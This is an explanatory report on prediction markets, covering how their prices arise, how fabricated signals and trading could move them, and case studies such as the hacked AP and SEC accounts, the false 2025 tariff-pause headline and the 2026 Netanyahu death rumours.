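# Fabricated signals, prediction markets, and the news and AI systems that read their prices

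## What is a prediction market, and what does its price mean?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The event may be an election result, a football score, next month's inflation figure or a politician saying a particular word in a speech. These markets were small for a long time. The University of Iowa opened one of the best known in 1988, as a research project on that year's US presidential election. Since 2024, prediction markets have grown into a large commercial business, and newsrooms, search products and AI systems now quote their prices as probabilities.

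An event contract usually pays $1 if the answer is "yes" and nothing otherwise. Suppose "yes" on the question "Will the bill pass by June 30?" trades at 30 cents. Someone who buys 100 "yes" shares pays $30. If the bill passes by the deadline, the shares pay $100, a profit of $70. If it doesn't, the buyer loses the $30. Another trader pays 70 cents for each matching "no" share, and the platform holds the combined $1 for each pair of shares until the answer is known.

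Traders' incentives explain why people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. A buyer who believes the bill has a 40% chance of passing values each share at 40 cents, and so expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying at 30. Anyone who puts the chance below 30% expects to gain by selling, or by buying "no". Purchases raise the price and sales lower it until neither side expects to profit from more trading. If this reading is sound, then across many contracts priced at 30 cents, about three in ten should pay out.

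### When 30 cents does not mean 30%

Fees are the simplest obstacle. If a trade costs 2 cents a share, a trader who puts the chance at 29% or 31% has no reason to trade at 30 cents. Small errors stay in the price because nobody earns anything by removing them. They hardly matter when a share is priced at 50 cents, but when it is priced at 2 cents, the error can be as large as the probability itself.

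A long wait for the payout can also keep a price too high. A trader who is certain that some minor candidate will not win the presidency in 2028 can buy "no" at 97 cents and collect $1 in two years, a gain of 3 cents. The same 97 cents in a savings account at 4% would earn almost 8 cents. Unless the platform pays interest on open positions, as some do, the trader is better off with the savings account, and the market continues to show a 3% chance for a candidate who has almost none.

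People also trade for reasons other than expected profit. An importer who would lose heavily from a new tariff may pay 35 cents for a contract on it even if the tariff looks only 30% likely, because the contract would pay a dollar just when the business needed the money. A risk-averse trader who thinks the probability is 45% may buy a few hundred shares at 30 cents and stop well before the price reaches 45, because each further share adds to the possible loss.

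A prediction market's price depends on how much money traders stake as well as on what they believe. Suppose every trader stakes a fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price *p*, the *Y* dollars on "yes" buy *Y/p* shares, and the *N* dollars on "no" buy *N/(1 − p)*. Every "yes" share needs a matching "no" share, so these numbers must be equal, which gives *p = Y/(Y + N)*. The price is then the share of the money on "yes". At 30 cents, 30% of the money belongs to traders who think the chance is higher than 30%, and the average belief could be some way above or below 30%. Real traders stake less when they see a smaller edge, which brings the price closer to an average of their beliefs, but richer traders still count for more in that average.

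This matters most in markets with few traders, which are the usual case. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, covers every contract settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026 on Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms. The median market drew $5,817 in trading over its whole life. The Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) covers 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races, across several platforms, and reports that 87% of them drew less than $10,000. Ten wallets (cryptocurrency accounts) supplied 17% of the congressional volume on Polymarket, and the top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of trading volume. One person can own several wallets, so there may be fewer independent opinions than wallets.

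The Collective's Polymarket study looked at 66,425 "longshot" bets, meaning purchases of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, and found that 14% of them won. The Collective considers this broadly in line with earlier research on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, which found that buyers slightly overpaid for unlikely outcomes. But 52% of the longshot bets on military and defence contracts won, when at most about a third should have won if the prices were accurate. A likely explanation is that some buyers knew what was coming, although the Collective warns that a high win rate can also occur because the public misjudged the odds.

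### How trades set the price

Kalshi and Polymarket use an order book, which is a list of standing offers. Suppose the best bid for "yes" is 29 cents, and sellers are offering 400 shares at 31 cents, 1,000 at 33 and 2,000 at 38. The platform might display 30 cents, the midpoint between the best bid and the cheapest offer. If somebody then buys 1,400 shares at once, the purchase costs $454 and uses up the first two offers. The cheapest remaining offer is 38 cents, so the midpoint rises to 33.5 cents, even though nobody has learned anything new about the event.

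Liquidity is how much money it takes to move a price by a given amount. In an order book, it depends on how many shares people are offering to buy or sell close to the current price. They can cancel these offers at any moment, and tend to when news breaks, because they do not want to trade with someone who knows more. A liquid market can therefore become thin (short of liquidity) within an hour.

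The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that will trade with anyone at any time. It raises the price of "yes" with every purchase and lowers it with every sale, using a formula fixed in advance. No human seller needs to be present, which makes the method useful for obscure questions. Liquidity depends on how much money the market's sponsor or users have put into the program. A modest purchase that can move the price from 30 cents to 45 when the fund is small might move it by only a cent when the fund is large.

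In both designs, the displayed price doesn't show the market's depth, which is how much money it would take to move the price. A news page would show the same 30% whether that amount was $50 or a million dollars.

### Who decides what happened

Trading ends with resolution, the decision on which side won. The contract's rules name a resolution source that settles the question, such as a statistical agency's release, a weather station at a particular airport, a music chart, or agreement among several news organisations on who has won a race. Kalshi makes the decision itself under those rules. Polymarket's offshore venue has relied on an outside system called UMA, in which somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody objects, in which case the dispute can go to a vote among holders of UMA's cryptocurrency.

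Strictly speaking, a price estimates the chance that the source will report the event in the way the rules require. This is usually nearly the same as the chance of the event itself, but the two can differ when a sensor is faulty, the source publishes late, or the rules are ambiguous.

The time limit in a contract's wording also affects its price. In a sample of 56 Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, the Collective found an average "yes" price of 10 cents for contracts that named an exact day, 25 cents for those that allowed up to a week, and 43 cents for those that allowed longer. Readers therefore need the time limit to interpret a quoted figure such as "10%".

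### The platforms and their size

Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. The CFTC tried to stop Kalshi from listing election contracts, but Kalshi won in court in 2024 and the CFTC, under new leadership, dropped its appeal in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*. Polymarket runs two platforms. The older one is offshore, takes cryptocurrency, and records every trade on a public blockchain under pseudonyms, which is why researchers know so much about it. Polymarket US is a separate, regulated exchange for American customers.

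Manifold and Metaculus are much smaller, and forecasters and AI researchers use both. Manifold's users trade play money, mostly against an automated market maker. They write their own questions and normally resolve them too. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, so it isn't a market. The site combines their probabilities into one forecast and rewards accuracy with a score or sometimes a prize. Nobody can move a Metaculus forecast by spending money, though a large number of accounts might move it.

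Trading on the two big platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, has grown rapidly. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, puts their combined monthly volume at $0.8 billion in July 2024, $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports a total of $19.46 billion for one week in late September, with Kalshi accounting for 80.5%. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) gives a record $123.6 billion for October, but this figure is second-hand. The article is an AI-generated news item that attributes the number to the venture capital firm a16z.

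These totals overstate the money involved. Kalshi counts $1 for every contract whatever its price, while Polymarket counts the dollars that change hands, as DeFi Rate's *Democrats 85% to Flip the House in 2026 Midterms* explains. A sale of 1,000 contracts at 10 cents therefore counts as $1,000 of volume on Kalshi and $100 on Polymarket. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) likewise reports that industry totals measure potential payouts rather than cash. Traders also reuse the same money many times. During July, when volume passed $50 billion, open interest (the value of contracts that traders still hold) fell from about $2 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July*. The fall came just after the football World Cup ended.

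Most trading on prediction markets is on sport. From July 2024 to April 2026, sport made up 80% of trading on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket's offshore venue, according to the Pew Research Center, while politics made up 4% and 32%. Radde (2026) found in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that people traded $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms across the two platforms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, and had already traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 elections. The midterm total equalled about 5% of all trading on the platforms in July alone. The contracts that newsrooms most like to quote are a small part of the market, and outside a few famous races they are thinly traded.

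### How accurate the prices have been

Election prices have a respectable record, but not a clearly better one than good statistical forecasts. The platforms made their name in 2024, when prices pointed to a Trump victory that opinion polls had not signalled. They did worse in 2026. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary, traders gave Francesca Hong overwhelming odds and misread the race (Grigera Naón, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, 2026). In the November midterms, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Polymarket's final prices implied a 94.5% chance of that in the House and 76% in the Senate, and Kalshi's were within a point on each (Morris, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling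 2026 U.S. House election*, 2026). The clearest miss was South Carolina's Senate race, where prices on both platforms implied a 70% chance for the Republican who lost (Reuters, *Democrat Andrews' South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds*, 2026). The companies usually reply that unlikely things happen, which is fair, since three in ten favourites at 70% ought to lose. The New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) is a better test. It found that for most of the race the markets did no better than forecasts built on polls and other indicators, but that they did better near Election Day, when polls and forecasts were out of date. Morris, whose FiftyPlusOne model is one of those forecasts, gives it a Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.043 for control of the Senate,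 against 0.056 for Polymarket and 0.060 for Kalshi. That comparison rests on a single outcome, and Morris concedes in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that the markets were ahead on individual races in the final days.

### From information to payment

Traders buy and sell based on information such as a poll, a post, a document or a sensor reading, and their trades set a price. Newsrooms, some of which have commercial agreements with the platforms, then report that price as a probability, as do AI systems. Traders may read the coverage and trade again. Payment depends on the resolution source, regardless of the price the day before. Someone with a fabricated poll would therefore try to mislead the traders, while someone able to alter a count or a reading would tamper with the source.

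## How could a fabricated signal pay off?

The usual classification of these schemes comes from *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992), a paper on the stock market. Information-based manipulation moves a price by spreading false information, while trade-based manipulation does so by buying or selling alone. Action-based manipulation relies on "actions that change the actual or perceived value of the asset" (*Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation*, 2013). On a prediction market, that means changing the event on which a contract pays, or the record of that event.

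### The routes to a false price

A manipulator can buy "yes" on an event contract, spread a false story that makes the event look more likely, and sell to traders who believe it. After the sale, the manipulator's profit doesn't depend on whether the event happens. The story is a synthetic signal, meaning fabricated or artificially inflated information that traders or machines may take as evidence. It could be a poll that nobody conducted, a forged document, or a wave of posts from accounts that one person controls. The method has worked on stocks. Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, made $800,000 from 11 manipulations by posting messages on Yahoo Finance boards, according to *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006).

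Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 US enforcement cases of stock manipulation from 1990 to 2001, and in the vast majority the manipulator was trying to push a price up. They suggest that restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of a fall) make it harder to profit from pushing a price down. In prediction markets, anyone can buy "no" as easily as "yes", so a false report that a bill has died is as useful to a manipulator as a false report that it has the votes. Unlike stocks, event contracts also expire, so a rumour that catches on only after resolution earns its author nothing.

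Trade-based manipulation is hard to profit from because buying pushes up the price the manipulator pays, and selling pushes down the price the manipulator receives. Aggarwal and Wu call this the unravelling problem. Allen and Gale showed how a trader with no inside knowledge can get around it. If other investors think a large buyer might have inside knowledge, some of them will buy too, and the manipulator can sell to them. Allen and Gale were interested in this kind of manipulation because the law had already dealt with the more obvious methods. In the working-paper version, *Stock Price Manipulation*, they note that the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 had made it illegal for managers to sell their own firm's shares short, or for anyone to release false information about a firm.

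Traders on Polymarket do seem to watch for people with inside knowledge. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* identifies 152 wallets active in military contracts that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their longshot bets. Around the US–Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, large traders and bots took positions that such wallets had taken first. The Collective's earlier study mentions AI bots built to spot possible insider trading and alert people to follow it. David Szakonyi, the Collective's co-founder, has cautioned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets, according to inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). A wallet that merely resembled an insider's might therefore attract the same followers, which is close to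 the condition in Allen and Gale's model. The evidence is mostly about timing, though, and the later buyers may have been reacting to the same news.

Action-based manipulation can pay off without followers, because a player who throws a match or a person who tampers with a sensor can hold the shares until resolution and collect the full dollar. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, divides this category into outcome manipulation, which changes the event, and resolution manipulation, which interferes with the process that turns evidence into a payout. The paper distinguishes both from informed trading, in which someone bets on private knowledge without interfering with the event or its resolution. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that traders have used action-based manipulation against Polymarket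 contracts that settle on a cryptocurrency's price, and that manipulation fell sharply after Polymarket began to settle them on an average price over time.

A bettor who holds 10,000 "yes" shares and can raise the chance of a "yes" from 20% to 80% by changing the event gains $6,000 on average, before the cost of a bribe and the risk of punishment. The bribe may cost the same whether the bettor holds 10,000 shares or 50,000, so Nechepurenko argues that borrowing money to hold more shares can make an unprofitable scheme profitable. The argument fails if larger positions are much easier to detect, or if buying them moves the price too far.

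A fourth route, outside the classification of stock manipulation, is to forge the odds themselves. Someone circulates a picture of a price that no market has shown, or falsely claims that the odds have jumped. This requires no stake and no trading. But anyone can check a forged price against the real one, whereas a price moved by trading passes that check. A forgery will therefore work best on people who see the number second-hand. It could also mislead traders on another platform who treat a rival's price as information. Forged odds are different from faked winnings, such as the wins that influencers staged in Polymarket's advertising, which Techdirt's *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (2026) describes.

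### What a swing in the price is worth

A manipulator's potential earnings are easiest to work out in a market run by an automated market maker, because a formula sets every price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the best-known formula, the constant-product rule. Manifold uses a more general version, which reduces to the constant-product rule in markets that open at 50%.

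The program holds a reserve of *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is

*n / (n + y)*

so "yes" becomes dearer as the program runs short of "yes" shares. When a trader spends *x* dollars on "yes", the program turns the money into *x* new shares of each kind, which it can do because a "yes" and a "no" together always pay exactly $1. It keeps the new "no" shares. It then gives the trader just enough "yes" shares to bring the product of its two reserves back to what it was before. If the trader receives *q* shares, then

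*(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn*

and solving for *q* gives

*q = x(n + x + y) / (n + x)*

A sale runs the same steps backwards.

In a market with 1,000 shares of each kind and no fees, "yes" starts at 50%. If a manipulator spends $250, the formula gives 250 × 2,250 / 1,250 = 450 "yes" shares, at an average of about 56 cents each. The reserves are now 800 "yes" and 1,250 "no", and the price of "yes" is 1,250 / 2,050, or 61%. The manipulator then spreads a false report, and the value of the 450 shares depends on how other traders respond.

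| What other traders do | Price when the manipulator starts selling | Sale returns | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the report and buy | 75% | $319 | +$69 |
| Nothing | 61% | $250 | $0 |
| Sell until the old price returns | 50% | $200 | −$50 |

The middle row shows the unravelling problem in its simplest form. If nobody else trades, the manipulator's sale exactly reverses the purchase. The manipulator profits only if other people push the price above 61%, where the purchase left it.

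Suppose the report either works and the price reaches 75%, or fails and traders restore 50%. The scheme breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the $69 gain equals the chance of failure multiplied by the $50 loss. That happens when the chance of success is 50 / (50 + 69), or about 42%. This leaves out the cost of producing the falsehood, any fees, and the risk of prosecution. If these come to $20, the report must succeed about 59% of the time to break even, and if they come to more than $69, the scheme loses money even when the report works.

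A bigger bet doesn't help much. If the manipulator spends $500 instead of $250, the purchase alone takes the price to 69%, which leaves less room for others to raise it. If the report again takes the price to 75%, the gain falls to about $59. If traders restore the price to 50%, the loss rises to about $167, so the scheme must succeed 74% of the time to break even. Nechepurenko makes the general point that the benefit of a given price swing grows in proportion to the position, but the cost of getting in and out eventually grows faster.

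Traders only have to believe the false report until the manipulator sells. Suppose the true chance of the event is 50%. Someone who kept the 450 shares until resolution would receive $225 on average, a loss of $25. Someone who sold at the peak would keep the $69 profit even if a correction appeared an hour later. Aggarwal and Wu found the same pattern in their stock cases. Prices rose during the manipulation, were higher when the manipulator sold than when the manipulator bought, and fell afterwards. Regulators had caught all of these schemes, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such schemes fail.

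The profit is harder to calculate in the order books of Kalshi and Polymarket. The program in the example must always trade, but people can withdraw their bids when they suspect something is wrong, and a manipulator with a large position may then find almost nobody to sell to.

The example also shows why manipulators earn little in thin markets. Its dollar amounts scale with the market's reserves. With reserves of 100 shares of each kind, a manipulator needs only $25 to reach 61%, but gains only about $7 if the report succeeds. With reserves of 100,000, the gain is about $6,900. The money comes from traders who believe the report, who in the original example spend $482 to lift the price from 61% to 75%. Even if the whole $5,817 traded in the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's median Polymarket market came from people chasing one false report, the manipulator would make about $840 under this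 pricing rule, which would hardly justify spending a week forging a document.

The scheme could earn more in a larger market, but moving the price would take more money. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used past trades to estimate how much money has accompanied a five-point move. Among contracts where they could detect an effect, the median was $21,773, ranging from $6,800 for a typical culture contract to $110,183 for a typical sports contract. A constant-product market as deep as the median one would hold about 206,000 shares of each kind. The scheme in the example would then need an outlay of about $52,000, and would earn about $14,000 or lose about $10,000. The false report would have to persuade other traders to put in roughly $99,000. These conversions are rough because Polymarket doesn't use this pricing rule, but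 they suggest how convincing a falsehood would have to be to earn a decent return.

### Profit and persuasion

Some manipulators may want to influence the people who read the price rather than make money from other traders. A campaign might want donors to think its candidate is gaining, and a government might want investors to think a rival is about to fall. They would treat a loss on the trade as an advertising cost.

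The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a film studio uses part of its marketing budget to buy "yes" in a market on whether its new film will earn $100 million in its opening weekend. It then points entertainment reporters to the rising price as evidence of strong demand. In the other, a foreign government makes a single six-figure trade in a thin market on whether a regime will fall by a given date. It then uses its networks of accounts to cite the new price as a neutral sign that the regime is in trouble.

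The two motives lead people to trade differently. A profit-seeker would like to buy all 450 shares at 50 cents, and regrets that the purchase moved the price to 61%. A persuader buys the shares to cause that move. The persuader may not need a false report and trades openly, while the profit-seeker would rather go unnoticed until the rumour spreads.

In the example, influencing the price costs the persuader little. If nobody responds, the persuader can sell the shares back for $250, so the temporarily higher price cost nothing. If traders restore the price to 50%, the persuader loses $50 by selling. Ibrahim and Zaki make the same point about their own estimates. Their median of $21,773 is the amount traded, and the influence costs only a fraction of that because the trader still owns the shares and can sell them later.

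Keeping the price up is harder than moving it once. Suppose traders sell back to 50% after every push, and the persuader buys again each time. Four pushes cost $1,000 and leave the persuader with 1,800 shares. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth $900 on average, so the expected loss is only $100. But the persuader will either gain $800 or lose $1,000, and other traders will have learned that somebody keeps overpaying. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices on Manifold at random and found that later traders undid only part of each push, so a persuader may not have to buy as often.

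Thin markets are also of limited use for persuasion, because few people see them. In the least prominent fifth of the markets that Ibrahim and Zaki studied, about $5,200 accompanied a five-point move, and news articles quoted the market's odds within a week of only 0.55% of large moves. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.93%. The Atlantic Council's thin regime market would therefore be cheap to move, but the government would have to publicize the price itself, as its networks of accounts do in the example.

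*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) describes traders in other markets who deliberately lose money on some trades to move a published price index, and who gain on larger positions tied to that index. These traders must be willing to lose money in the market they manipulate, but they don't need a large share of it. A company or an investor could do the same in a prediction market if its other holdings react to the published odds on, say, a merger. The profit would then come from those holdings, so a check for suspicious winnings on the prediction market would miss it.

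Trading records rarely show a trader's motive. Someone who loses money on a large purchase may have intended it as propaganda, used it as a hedge, or acted on an honest but mistaken opinion.

### Do open markets invite rumours?

Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) argues that prediction markets help people who produce falsehoods choose what to make them about. Alethea, a company that tracks online disinformation for business clients, is mainly concerned with content farms, which produce large numbers of cheap articles and videos, increasingly with AI, and make their money from advertising. Content farms already use search trends to choose topics. They can learn more from a list of open markets, because it shows which uncertain events people have put money on. If traders give a chief executive a 40% chance of leaving, a content farm can infer that there is an audience for videos that present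 the departure as settled.

Alethea adds that markets tend to open on questions that official sources have not yet clearly answered. Speculation about these questions is plausible and hard to refute, so a content farm can exaggerate an ambiguous earnings report without inventing anything. A busy market also attracts news coverage and searches, which give the farm more to write about. None of this requires coordination. The farm earns money from advertising whether or not it holds any shares, and traders may react to the content without knowing where it came from.

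A content farm that did bet could succeed less often than the manipulator in the example and still break even, because its false story would bring in advertising revenue. The earlier calculation counted the falsehood only as a cost. If the story earned $20 in advertising, the break-even success rate would fall from 42% to about 25%. In a small market, the advertising could easily be worth more than the bet.

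The incentive is plausible, but Alethea's evidence that anyone has acted on it is weak. The report's main cases compare the volume of online posts with the movement of a market. Alethea counted about 1,600 posts alleging that Tim Cook was stepping down from Apple between November 2025, when a Polymarket contract on his departure opened, and April 2026. The posts spiked in mid-November, when the odds were at their highest. In April, Apple announced that Cook would step down, and the contract resolved to "yes". Some of the posts were overconfident, but their main claim came true, which makes them an odd example of disinformation. Alethea also found about 1,500 posts alleging that Beyond Meat, a maker of plant-based food, was bankrupt, although the company had not filed for bankruptcy. The posts and the odds both jumped in late March, but so did general interest in the company, because it published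 its quarterly results then. Bad results could have prompted the bets and the posts separately.

Alethea says it asserts no causal relationship in these cases. It also sells a monitoring platform. Its report advises companies to treat open markets as an early warning of damaging rumours, and ends by offering a demonstration of the platform. A better test would compare rumours about companies that have an open market with rumours about similar companies that have none, or look for a change when a market opens. Alethea does neither, so its figures can't show whether a market encouraged a rumour or the rumour would have spread anyway.

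## What happened when false reports and fake polls reached traders?

Trades timed to the minute are better evidence than Alethea's counts of posts. If a price jumps just after a false report and falls back when the report is denied, the report very likely caused the jump. The best records of this kind come from stock and crypto markets.

### Four false reports, minute by minute

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. KQED puts the post at 1:07 pm Eastern time. The Dow Jones index of large US companies began to fall at 1:08, lost about 150 points (1%) in two minutes, and had recovered nearly all of it by 1:13, according to *Syrian hackers claim AP hack that tipped stock market by $136 billion*. The S&P 500, a broader index, fell 0.93%. Reuters converted that into a loss of $136.5 billion,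 and International Business Times and many others repeated the figure. It measures the fall in the paper value of all the shares in the index. The people who actually lost money were those who sold during the dip, and their losses went to the buyers. The Associated Press soon announced that the report was false, and the White House spokesman said the president was fine.

A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had a smaller effect on May 22, 2023. Several accounts spread the image, which many observers suspected was AI-generated, and markets dipped for ten minutes, according to AFP's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). The S&P 500 lost 0.3%, while gold and US government bonds rose slightly, as they tend to when investors are frightened, an Associated Press fact-check in the Dumas Clarion reported. The fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon stands,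 denied the explosion just before 10:30 am, and so did the Pentagon. Local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes, according to Kertscher at the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

On January 9, 2024, investors were waiting for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to decide whether to allow exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that hold bitcoin. At 4:11 pm, an intruder used the SEC's X account to announce falsely that it had approved them. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, or about 2%, to almost $48,000, as DW's *Bitcoin surges after US regulator X account hack* (2024) reported. The SEC's timeline (2024) shows that staff posted a denial from the account of the chairman, Gary Gensler, at 4:26 and another from the SEC's account at 4:42. Bitcoin then fell by more than $2,000, to below its starting point, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama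 Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*. The man had received about $50,000 for helping the intruders get in, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

Polymarket had a contract on whether the SEC would approve a bitcoin ETF by January 15. ForkLog's *Polymarket Users Lower Bitcoin ETF Approval Odds to 84%* reports that the price momentarily touched 100% on January 10, then stood at 84%, about 5% lower than a day earlier. ForkLog doesn't attribute the spike to the false post, but the date is consistent with that explanation. The post appeared at 4:11 pm in Washington, when it was already January 10 in Moscow, and ForkLog also publishes in Russian. If the inference is right, this is one of the clearest cases of a fabricated announcement moving an event contract. Like bitcoin, the contract rose on the post and then fell below its earlier level. The SEC approved the funds the day after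 the false post, so traders who kept their "yes" shares collected the full dollar on each.

The false headline of April 7, 2025 moved prices much further. Shares had been falling since President Trump announced new tariffs on April 2. On the morning of the 7th, Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause, and he gave a noncommittal answer. A false headline then circulated that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The S&P 500 rose by over 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain, according to Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that a CNBC employee put the headline on screen by 10:18 am, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it, and that Reuters sent it out two minutes later,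 citing CNBC.

*Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025), another PolitiFact check, gives the fullest timeline. Prices began to climb at 10:09. The earliest post Czopek found came two minutes later, from an account with nearly 700 followers. At 10:13 the claim was repeated by Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. A CNBC correspondent reported a denial from the White House press secretary at 10:33, and a White House account issued its own at 10:38. Roberts says the White House took an hour to respond, but Czopek and the Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) both report that the confusion lasted less than half an hour. Nobody has established where the headline came from, though it may have been an honest misreading of the Hassett interview.

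The people who run Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they had judged the headline credible "given the market movement". Traders apparently reacted to a false report, and their reaction persuaded others that it was true. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

### Paid articles and promotional bots

A false post from a hijacked account can move prices within minutes, and the account's owner has every reason to deny it. Paid articles promoting a small company's shares work more slowly, and often nobody with authority contradicts them. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) studied 171 such articles by 20 authors about 47 companies. The sample came from an SEC investigation that began with an undercover whistle-blower, so the articles were almost certainly fake.

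In the three days after a fake article, trading in the company's shares rose by over 50% more than it did after a genuine article on the same platform. The share price also became about 40% more volatile. Share prices of the smallest tenth of companies rose by an average of 8% over six months, lost all of that gain within a year, and ended 2.5% below where they began. Fake articles had no effect on large companies' share prices.

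The articles probably didn't cause all of the 8% rise. Small companies tended to issue press releases and official filings at the same time, and Kogan and colleagues found signs that insiders had positioned themselves to profit. The figure therefore measures the effect of a whole promotional campaign. A second study of the same SEC crackdown, *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, also found that fake articles drew more attention than genuine ones, but it found no discernible rise in share prices, according to Advisor Perspectives (2018). The two results may be compatible. If the effect exists only among tiny companies and builds up over months, an average over more companies or fewer days could easily miss it.

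Both studies suggest that readers couldn't spot the fakes. Kogan and colleagues found that readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in comments after the investigation became public, but no more often under fake articles than under real ones. Readers seem to have become suspicious of everything. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), the published version of the paper, reports that trading in small companies fell by 23.5% after the SEC's announcement, and that the response to news on these platforms weakened even for legitimate articles.

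People who write fake articles publish more of them in the days before a company's quarterly results, when uncertainty and attention are highest, according to research described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). The articles lose their influence once the real figures appear. Interest in event contracts often builds in a similar way before the vote, verdict or data release that settles them.

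Bots can promote a stock without any article. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, collected about 9 million tweets on US stocks from May to September 2017. They found a bot swarm, which is a large group of automated accounts that act together while posing as independent people. The accounts mentioned obscure, low-value companies alongside famous ones, so that people following the famous company would also see the obscure one. A detection program classified 71% of the accounts that posted suspicious tweets as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% of them within a few months. Retweets made up 76% of the messages about stocks traded outside the main exchanges, compared with 21% for stocks on the New York Stock Exchange.

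These figures show that somebody promoted the shares on a large scale, but not that anyone bought them. Cresci and colleagues do mention Cynk Technology, an unknown company that was briefly worth $6 billion in 2014. They attribute that valuation to trading programs that mistook a fake online discussion for real interest, but their only support is a press article.

### The rumours of Netanyahu's death

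In March 2026, false reports spread that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had died. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February 28, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have struck Netanyahu's office. Forged screenshots showed the prime minister's account announcing his death. A blurred frame from a press conference seemed to show a hand with six fingers, and people took this as a sign that the video was AI-generated. Netanyahu's account posted a clip from a coffee shop to end the rumour, but an Iranian news agency said that clip was fake too.

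People have drawn opposite lessons from what happened on Polymarket. Goldenberg (2026), who runs a national security consultancy, says in *Prediction Market Cheating Gets Creative* that a contract on whether Netanyahu would be out of office by the end of the year rose roughly 15 points in a week, with about $9 million flowing in on March 14 and 15. Goldenberg concludes that AI-generated rumours can already move prices far enough for traders to profit, even when nobody intends it. In *Polymarket's 5-cent signal*, the crypto news site CoinDesk looked instead at the contract on whether Netanyahu would be out by March 31, which stayed at 4 to 5 cents, and presented that price as proof that traders had seen through the rumour.

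The two contracts had very different amounts of money in them. The prices below come from Polyguana's *Netanyahu out by...?*, a snapshot from about March 15. They are based on the assumption that the 97, 88 and 58 cents it lists are prices for "no". The trading totals come from Accrue, which recorded them after the end of April.

| Netanyahu out by | Price of "yes", about March 15 | Total traded |
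|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 3 cents | $104.2 million |
| June 30 | 12 cents | $5.4 million |
| End of 2026 | 42 cents | $1.2 million |

Goldenberg's $9 million can't all have gone into the year-end contract, which attracted only $1.2 million in total. Struct's *Netanyahu out by end of 2026?* gives almost the same total. Most of the $9 million presumably went into the March contract, whose price hardly changed.

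The 15-point rise is harder to check. PolyPulse's *Netanyahu out by end of 2026?* lists the year-end contract at 47.5% with 293 days left, which puts the snapshot on March 13. The price was about 42% on March 15, and Future Express (2026), an automated and not very reliable news site, gives 43% for March 16. A rise from the low thirties earlier in the month would fit these figures, but the price was falling around the time Goldenberg says the money arrived. The snapshots are too far apart to rule out a brief spike between them.

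Comparing the March and December contracts is a better way to judge how much of the rise came from the rumour. A prime minister who has died is out of office by both March 31 and December 31, so traders who believed the rumour should have pushed both contracts up by about the same number of points. The March contract's price was 5 cents at most, so it can't have risen by more than 5 points. This suggests that belief in Netanyahu's death explains no more than a third of a 15-point rise in the December contract.

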